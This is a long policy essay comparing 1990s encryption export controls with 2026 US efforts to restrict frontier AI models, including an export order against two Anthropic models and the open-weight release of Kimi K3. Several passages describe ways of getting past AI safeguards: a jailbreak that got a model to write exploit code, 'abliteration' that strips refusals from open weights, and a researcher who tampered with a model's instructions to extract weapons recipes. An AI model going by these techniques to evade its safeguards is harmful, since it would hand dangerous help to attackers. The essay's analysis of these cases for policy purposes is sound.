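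Some of the damage outlasted the rules because web servers and browsers kept the old export settings for compatibility. In 2015 researchers discovered two attacks, named FREAK and Logjam, that could make modern software use those settings. David Adrian and colleagues, who found Logjam, calculated that an attacker could break into connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular websites with encryption. The old settings also left American users vulnerable, though the export rules were never meant to affect them.

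It is harder to say how long the controls delayed strong encryption. In the early 1990s, computers were slow and few people shopped or banked online, so companies might have been in no hurry to adopt it even without the rules. The controls may have served their original purpose for some years, but outsiders cannot check because American intelligence agencies have not published how many messages they could read because the encryption in exported products was weak.

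The export rules failed to keep strong encryption out of other countries. PGP spread abroad almost as soon as it was released, and Karn points out that the code on the diskette he was barred from exporting had been on foreign websites for years. Foreign programmers also wrote their own encryption software. PGP's main encryption method, IDEA, came from Switzerland. In Australia, Eric Young used Netscape's published description of its security system to write a free version with full-length keys. It became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the internet later relied on. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 used strong methods.

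This supports the prediction that restriction sends work abroad, although the work moved to places such as Australia and Switzerland rather than to hostile states. American firms kept most of the market but lost the ability to sell their best product to foreigners.

The controls therefore had most effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their computer. Officials had justified the controls by citing smugglers and terrorists, but these people were the most likely to avoid them, because they had a strong reason to download PGP and could do so for free. Some of them were no doubt careless, so weak default encryption would still have been useful to an intelligence agency.

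### Encryption programs and frontier models

People can copy a model's weights as easily as they copied PGP, except that the files are larger. But making a new frontier model is much harder than writing an encryption program.

| | PGP in the 1990s | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Making one independently | Published mathematics, a few programmers and ordinary computers | Published methods, a specialised staff, and thousands of AI chips for weeks or months |
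| Size | Small enough to print as a book | About a terabyte for the largest open-weight models |
| Running it | Any personal computer | At least 13 H100s to hold a terabyte of weights |

The last figure is based on an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Renting 13 H100s at $3 an hour each costs about $40 an hour, which many organisations could afford. Nobody could export the weights as a book, because they would fill more than 300 million pages, even at one character per byte and 3,000 characters a page.

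Of these differences, the ease of writing a new program probably did the most to defeat the encryption controls. Even if every American had obeyed the law and no copy of PGP had left the country, foreign programmers would still have had the mathematics and the computers, and Young's work shows that they knew how to use them. Keeping the files secure would have gained the United States a few years at most.

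A hosted frontier model differs from PGP because a foreign developer who has read every published paper would still have to do the training run. An export control on the model therefore protects something that others cannot easily replace. The US government's June 2026 order restricted two Claude models of this kind, so PGP is a poor guide to whether the order could work.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the case closely resembles PGP, and BIS's 2011 reasoning applies equally well. A government can still regulate cloud companies that run the model and firms that build it into products, much as the 40-bit rule restricted Netscape. That would reduce ordinary use but do little to stop a determined user with enough chips, who matters most if the main concern is a single catastrophic misuse.

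As models age, controlling them also becomes more like controlling PGP. The nanochat program, which trains a model that matches GPT-2, would make a book of about 160 pages at 50 lines a page. A state could not withhold a model of GPT-2's ability today, just as it could not withhold encryption in 1995. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold every year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would need no more compute than Karpathy's January run after about seven years, though progress on small machines is probably slower than sixfold a year.

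Commercial demand also helped to end the encryption controls. Banks, shops and software companies needed strong encryption to do business online, and American sellers could point to foreign rivals who already offered it. AI companies can make the same argument, though it is weaker where no foreign model is nearly as good as theirs. Wider use of encryption deprived the government of some intelligence but protected nearly everyone's data. If an AI model could help an amateur make a pathogen, a government would have a stronger reason to accept the commercial losses and, under Martin's test, a better chance of defending its controls in court.

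## Whether AI research can be classified as secret

Export rules limit where people may send code, while classification makes it a crime to show the code to anyone without permission, at home or abroad. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said White House officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI. If his account is correct, senior officials saw secrecy as an answer to the argument that nobody can control software.

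### Andreessen's account

Andreessen has told the story in at least two ways. In July 2024 he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, recorded a podcast explaining why they supported Donald Trump for president. They said they had warned the Biden administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, might mean banning some kinds of higher mathematics. According to Fortune (2024), Andreessen gave what he described as the "verbatim" reply, in which officials said that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, that this research had "vanished", and that they would "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". He said he could not tolerate the idea of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

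He gave the second version to Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in January 2025, in an interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. He dated the meeting to May 2024 and said that he and Horowitz had asked how anyone could control open-source AI, since it was "just math and code on the internet". In this account, officials again mentioned the physics of the Cold War, but they made their threat conditional, saying they would act "If we need to do that for math or A.I." He also said they wanted two or three large companies, under direct government control, to run the whole industry.

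In both versions, officials claim the power to classify AI mathematics. The versions differ on whether the officials meant to use it, and both wordings can be exact only if the officials made the point twice. Andreessen also had a political interest in the story. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reports that he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump's campaign.

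Fortune printed no reply from the White House. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the two investors naming officials they had met, including Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. In those quotes, the investors don't say which official talked about classification. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) cautions that nobody knew how the people Andreessen met would remember the conversation, and that the administration's public policy was less drastic. The administration's main order on AI left developers free to publish their work.

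Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that officials should understand what a measure will do before they adopt it. He considered chip controls unusual because they were clearly worth having early. This view is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to classify mathematics, though an official could hold it and still keep classification as an option.

MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, reports that in March 2026 David Sacks, whom Trump had appointed as his AI adviser, endorsed a clip of Andreessen describing the Biden administration's plans. Sacks had not worked for that administration, so his endorsement adds little evidence. The part of the clip that the site describes is about start-ups, which Andreessen said were "not going to be allowed to exist", rather than about making mathematics secret.

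### What existing powers cover

Even if Andreessen remembers correctly what officials said, they may have overstated their powers. Three American laws and orders let the government keep technical information secret, and each covers only a limited kind.

| Power | Information it covers | AI work it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | Models and methods from government laboratories, or from contracts that give the government control of the results |
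| Atomic Energy Act | "Restricted data" about nuclear weapons, whoever produces it | A private model or dataset, if it contains such data |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications | A method that its inventor tries to patent |

The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to the power Andreessen described, because it applies even to information that a private person works out without government help. But it covers only nuclear information. If a company's model produced a workable nuclear bomb design, the company might hold restricted data, but the Act would not cover the method used to train the model.

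The government tested this power in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), when it sued over an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its legal power was strongest on this subject, and it had an obvious reason to use it. But it dropped the suit after similar material was published elsewhere, which made suppressing the article pointless. The case also casts doubt on the claim that classified physics "vanished", since some of it was evidently within reach of people outside the government.

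The Invention Secrecy Act has already been applied to technology closely related to software. In 1978 the government used it to impose a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida. His case shows that the law can apply to work with a civilian use, and that an inventor may attract an order just by applying for a patent. An AI developer can avoid this by not applying. Many software methods are useful without a patent, and the patent office does not examine code that a programmer only posts online.

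National Security Decision Directive 189 limits secrecy by leaving fundamental research free of restrictions as long as it is unclassified. A university group studying why neural networks learn would normally benefit from this. The protection is limited, because the directive does not prevent the government from classifying work that already falls under one of the government's other powers.

### Government work, private work and published code

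The government has the strongest case for classifying AI research when it pays for the work under a contract that gives it control of the results. It can then classify the code, weights and methods under the existing executive order. Funding alone may not be enough, because Directive 189 is meant to leave fundamental research unrestricted when a grant pays for it and the university controls the results.

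The government would find it much harder to classify research that a company pays for itself and keeps confidential. Unless the work involves nuclear weapons data or a patent application, none of the three powers clearly applies. The government could offer the company a contract that requires secrecy, and the company might accept. Forcing secrecy on an unwilling company would probably take a new statute, perhaps one that treated certain AI methods as the Atomic Energy Act treats bomb designs.

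Congress would find such a statute difficult to write. A bomb design has few other uses, but the same training method can improve a weapons system, a translation service and a program for reading X-rays. Andreessen's example of linear algebra exaggerates the problem, since nobody could make a standard university subject secret and no sensible legislature would try. A statute could cover only narrower categories, such as methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for a frontier model. But officials would have to recognise such a method before its inventors published it, and the inventors often do not know how well an idea works until others have tried it on larger models.

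The statute would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Under the test in *Junger v. Daley*, the government might be able to justify secrecy for a company's unpublished method. It probably could not justify secrecy for code that thousands of people had already downloaded, however dangerous the code was, because secrecy would no longer be an effective remedy.

Open-source AI is therefore the least promising target for classification, although it was the subject of Andreessen's question. The government could classify its own improvements to an open model, but it could not make the public version secret again.

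### Secret tests and public ownership

In 2026 the US government kept part of its own work on AI secret. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said that only the participating companies would see the details. According to Techdirt, the framework lets a developer submit a new model up to 30 days before release, and the government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified set of tests. Officials can also share the model with federal agencies and trusted companies.

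The existing powers cover this because the tests belong to the government. Hiding the questions is also plausibly justified, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well on them, and detailed questions about hacking might help an attacker. But the secrecy extends beyond the questions. Axios points out that outside researchers, other companies and American allies have to guess how the policy works, and Techdirt reports complaints that this favours large firms. The framework reportedly does not cover open models.

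Public ownership could let the government classify more AI research. In June 2026 Sacks, by then out of office, attacked Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to hold shares in AI companies. Fortune reports that Sacks called it a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation. Holding some of a company's shares would not give the government ownership of its research, so the proposal would not automatically bring the company's methods under the classification order. Full nationalisation would, because the government would then own the information. The government would first need the legal authority to take over a frontier laboratory, but it could then classify the laboratory's work without Congress passing a special law on AI secrets.

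Douthat presented Andreessen with the case the Biden administration might have made for strong government control, which was that the United States should lead in AI while keeping a technology that could change the world away from its enemies. Secrecy serves the second aim if a rival would otherwise learn an important method from a public paper, and it is easier to enforce at two or three companies than at hundreds. Andreessen objected that strong government control of a few companies would shut out start-ups and let politicians control what AI systems may say. Secrecy would make that danger harder to judge, since outsiders could not check the models or the officials supervising them.

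### What secrecy could achieve

Classifying a method that only one laboratory knows might delay its use elsewhere. If nobody rediscovers the method, the formula for the wait with eight H100s also gives the length of the laboratory's lead, with the method's gain in place of the machine's shortfall. Keeping the Chinchilla correction and its 3.7-fold gain secret would have given its owner a lead of about 1.2 years if other methods improved threefold a year, or about nine months if they improved sixfold. For the transformer, with an estimated 350-fold gain, the lead at those rates would have been 5.3 and 3.3 years, respectively.

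The figures for the transformer are especially uncertain. Measured rates of progress include the transformer's own effect, so a field without it would have advanced more slowly and the lead could have lasted longer. But a foreign team might have had the same idea and tested it cheaply. A rival could also make up for a 3.7-fold disadvantage by using 3.7 times as many chips, if it could get them.

Classification could protect unpublished weights for longer, because a rival must steal the files or train a comparable model. Criminal penalties for leaking would give employees another reason to guard the weights. The protection would still depend on the developer's security, because a rival needs to steal only one copy.

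Once copies are public, classification has the same weakness as the encryption controls. It could stop an American company from improving a published model, and officials and contractors from discussing what they know about it, but it could not stop a foreign user who already has the files from improving the model. By trying to suppress the files, the government would also show everyone else which ones were worth finding.

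## The US export order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Within hours, no customer anywhere could use either one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

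### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg later obtained a copy. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says the letter forbade Anthropic to give Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The definition of a foreign national covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, and organisations incorporated abroad.

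The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

### The stated reasons

According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick justified the order in the letter by saying there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He didn't explain what those users might do with them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

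Officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model does what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day with other models. The company later tested this claim and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the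 Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. But two days after the order, more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

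Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI. His testimony and Anthropic's account of CAISI's view could both be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. An official could reasonably worry that the Amazon method was a step towards one, though nothing either side has made public shows that it was.

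Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein writes that, if Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the order looks like an overreaction at best and further punishment at worst.

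### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which credited the talks with "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on an attached list. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, adds that the exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

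The order of release makes sense given who used each model. Officials could read a list of Mythos's users because it had only a few known partners. They couldn't do this for Fable, which was open to anyone with an account.

Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. This became partly clear on 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models after eighteen days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look harmful. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also interrupted more harmless coding work than before.

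Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed other terms. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes it, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to inform the government of malicious activity, and to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more concrete:

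- The government gets early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and can test their safeguards before a broad release.
- Anthropic tells officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and compute for joint research.
- It works with other companies on a shared voluntary standard.

Fable became available again on 1 July. The government had therefore gained continuing influence over Anthropic's releases, including future models, without passing a law or publishing a rule.

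### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law fairly clearly covers some ways of sharing a model. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, apply to technology as well as goods, so sending a model's weights abroad is easy to treat as an export. Giving them to a foreign employee in California can also count as a "deemed export", because the regulations treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. But a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the weights.

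Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the government privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS had already used such letters to block chip sales to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against all foreign persons, whatever their country or purpose.

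*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, focuses on the word "release". When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access, because the person has not learned how the technology works. Someone who uses Fable does not see its weights, source code or architecture, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released the model to that person.

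Mayer Brown adds that BIS had told companies in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such access. Like the later rule on rented chips, the bill raises doubt about whether existing law covers remote access.

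The government could make two arguments in response. The first is that a foreign laboratory could use Fable's answers to train its own model, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with reverse engineering. The regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can work back from it to a program's source code. The comparison is imperfect because reverse engineering is slow and difficult, whereas DeepSeek's experiments showed that training on a strong model's answers can be the easier way to improve a small one. But distillation requires questions in bulk, so it is a poor reason to call a single conversation an export, though it is a reason to control customers who send millions of questions.

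Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests the other answer. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. If Fable tells a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer itself may be an export. This avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But it would not by itself justify cutting off a user who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

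He called the government's authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, whose text weakened his theory. The Harvard essay notes that the letter restricted the two models by name, did not mention individual answers, and did not say which controlled items those answers would help anyone to make. The essay also considers the emergency sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but finds it an even weaker basis, partly because it protects the exchange of "informational materials".

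A lawsuit brought the question before a court. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software, sued in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion used Fable and had employees in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted and that the law on informational materials protected Fable's answers. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had withdrawn its claims. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said that the case "was never just about Legion" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The suit ended without a ruling, so the government can send another such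 letter and the next recipient will face the same uncertainty.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights

The Biden administration had tried to control models in a way that fits export law better. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for limiting how many chips each country could buy, would also have required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The administration exempted published weights, and so accepted the copying premise for any model that people could already download.

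In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation". BIS did not formally remove it until the remote-access rule of November 2026. The category for weights was out of use when officials wanted to act against Fable, and it would have been little help to them anyway. A control on weights covers a company that ships the files to a data centre in another country or gives them to a foreign engineer, but not a customer who only sends the model questions.

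Rozenshtein warns that strictly enforcing such a control might also keep a developer's foreign researchers from accessing the model whose faults they were supposed to fix.

### GPT-5.6 and the June executive order

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that relied on cooperation. It told agencies to set up the voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August. Under the framework, developers and officials could also agree on "trusted partners" who would get a new model early. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, which would mean the company had gone through the testing described in the framework.

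OpenAI took the voluntary path with its next model, under some pressure. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI said it had previewed GPT-5.6 to the government and, at the government's request, would release it first to a small group of partners. Accounts differ slightly on the government's part in choosing them. OpenAI said only that it had told the government of their participation, while Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, calls them "government-approved". OpenAI called the arrangement short-term and said it should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of the government picking customers.

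No export order was needed this time, and Kessler's testimony suggests that the threat of one was part of the reason. Asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary scheme, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic. The State, Defense and Energy Departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application.

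A company can therefore decline to take part, but it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. The government gets much of the effect of a licensing system without publishing a standard that a developer could meet or a court could check. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Members of Congress had already warned Lutnick on 18 June, in the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), that the order raised questions for the whole industry. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, likewise blames the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and of any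 remedy milder than a shutdown.

### What users lost

The order cut off every user, though it was meant to exclude only a few hostile ones. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Companies that had built products on Fable, such as Legion, got no warning.

Defenders also lost a tool. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in software. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found it "baffling" that the same government was loosening its controls on chip sales to China. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. It is hard to say how much ground they gained in eighteen days. The shutdown may have a more lasting effect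 on foreign customers, who now know that an American model can suddenly become unavailable and may prefer one they can run themselves.

With better identity checks, a provider could cut off some customers under such an order and keep serving the rest, as Anthropic did with the listed organisations from 26 June. But hundreds of millions of people would have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot, and a foreign intelligence officer could still borrow an American's account.

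### The same order against a downloaded model

The shutdown was quick because the government knew whom to tell. All the lawful copies were on servers owned by Anthropic or the large American cloud companies that offered its models, and Anthropic had staff, customers and money to lose if it disobeyed.

If Anthropic had instead published Fable's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived.

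| Step taken in June 2026 | Fable on company servers | Fable with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop foreign use | Anthropic switched the model off | Anthropic could take down its own copy, but not those on other people's machines |
| Readmit trusted users | Anthropic opened Mythos to a list of organisations | Anyone with the files and enough chips could run the model, listed or not |
| Repair the safeguards | A new classifier checked every request | Users could run the model without the classifier |
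| Watch for misuse | Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days and looked for attacks | Anthropic would see nothing |

The third row matters most for security. Much of the difference between Fable and Mythos comes from classifiers that run alongside the model, so anyone with Fable's weights would be close to having Mythos. Anthropic also trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but projects like s1 show that changing an existing model's behaviour can take very little compute.

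The law would also have helped officials less if the weights had been published, because the export regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and published files fit that exemption well. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the exemption even for a hosted model. With published weights, officials would have been in roughly the same position as they were with PGP in 1991.

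A hosted model can still be stolen or distilled, and controlling one company's model does not stop others from building their own. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States should concentrate on regulating it at home. The June order is weak evidence against them, because it removed a product from sale for less than three weeks and did nothing to slow a foreign laboratory's training. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already find every flaw in the Amazon report, and a letter to an American company could not have withdrawn it.

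## Kimi K3 and the dispute over restricting open-weight models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic brought Fable back, and published the weights on 27 July. After that, a government could not have withdrawn the model by sending the developer a letter. The same was true of earlier open-weight models, but most were further behind the best closed ones, so governments had less reason to worry about them.

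### The distance between open and closed models

Moonshot ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of every other model in its own tests, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 also scored above Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2, a set of tasks taken from paid jobs, and came second only to Fable on AA-Briefcase, which tests AI agents on office work. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* says open models had not come this close to the state of the art since Meta's Llama 3 in 2024.

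The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found a longer lag for two slightly older Chinese models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks.

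These figures differ partly because they depend on the test and on who runs it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites DeepSeek's own report that a model it released in December 2025 beat OpenAI's GPT-5, then four months old, on many reasoning benchmarks. Five months later, CAISI's broader evaluation put DeepSeek's next major model about eight months behind. Developers choose which results to publish and can train for well-known tests, so their own comparisons probably understate the lag.

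The lag is roughly how long a government can keep an ability out of general circulation by controlling hosted models. It may be very short, since K3's weights appeared seven weeks after Fable's first release and K3 came close to Fable on several tests. If Moonshot copied some of Fable's abilities by distillation, as the White House alleges, Anthropic's product helped close the gap.

### Downloading and running K3

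K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes and offices have.

Running the model is harder. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, but the chips have to hold all of them, because the next token may need different ones. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set-up guide for a free program that runs language models, estimates that K3 needs 1,680 gigabytes of chip memory, and gives settings for sixteen H200s or eight GB300s. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes running the model on sixteen H200s, with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis, but a single group of users needs fewer than a company serving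 many customers at once. The rental site Vast.ai offers compressed versions that fit on one machine, according to its page *Kimi K3*, though heavy compression usually makes a model somewhat worse.

Renting sixteen H200s costs $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month, assuming a price of $4 an hour for each. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same speed, so this machine would not exceed the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty, and its owner could run K3 without registering anything.

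Training K3 took far more computing power than running it does. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If K3 took about that much, sixteen H200s at 40 per cent of full speed would need a century to train it. The equipment premise is therefore false for making such a model but close to true for using one. Once a developer publishes the weights, everyone else needs only enough equipment to run the model.

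Moonshot also gave up most of its legal control. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone run the model, alter it and sell copies. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its corporate group's revenue passes $20 million in a year, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". No clause lets Moonshot withdraw the licence, and anyone intending harm would ignore such a clause.

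Copies of K3 spread quickly after its release. On release day, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free software for running K3 and for training it further by reinforcement learning. Nvidia listed the model on its platform, and Dell's *Kimi K3* page offers it for one of the company's servers. About a week after the release, a private user of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had a separate copy of the weight files and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* description there. If Moonshot deleted its own files, these people and companies would still have theirs.

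### Safeguards on a published model

A user can stop a published model from refusing dangerous requests by retraining it or by using a cheaper method called abliteration. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that when a chat model refuses a request, its internal activity shifts in one characteristic direction. A user can find that direction by comparing the model's activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, then edit the weights so that the model can no longer make the shift. The method worked on all 13 open models the team tested, with little loss of other abilities.

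A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

Mindgard also got past the safeguards of an older Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, without changing the weights. Over a week, a researcher interfered with the model's standing instructions and got it to respond as if it were in a closed test environment. Mindgard says the model then produced recipes for explosives and nerve agents, and wrote instructions for a second AI assistant with even fewer limits. Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, and the account does not establish that the recipes would have worked. Anthropic has repaired a similar weakness in Fable, but Moonshot can repair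 only the copies of its model that it runs itself. Moonshot did not respond to Mindgard or CBS.

Developers also cannot monitor how a model is used when people run it themselves. CBS reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts. If the same people had run K3 on rented chips, Moonshot would have had no record of their questions.

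### The US debate

K3 and other Chinese releases led some officials in Washington to consider restricting open-weight models. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit such models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* and Microsoft (2026) carry the same text. The companies compared open weights to the open software that earlier American businesses had built on, and argued that open weights would give more people access to AI and more control over it. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban, saying that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'.

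Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". He wants compulsory government review of powerful models before release, whether open or closed, but he did not ask for a ban.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Google and Microsoft rent out computers, so all three gain when customers can run their own models. Anthropic sells access to hosted models and loses customers to free ones. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence about the risk from people who sell neither computing nor access to models, though either side could still be right.

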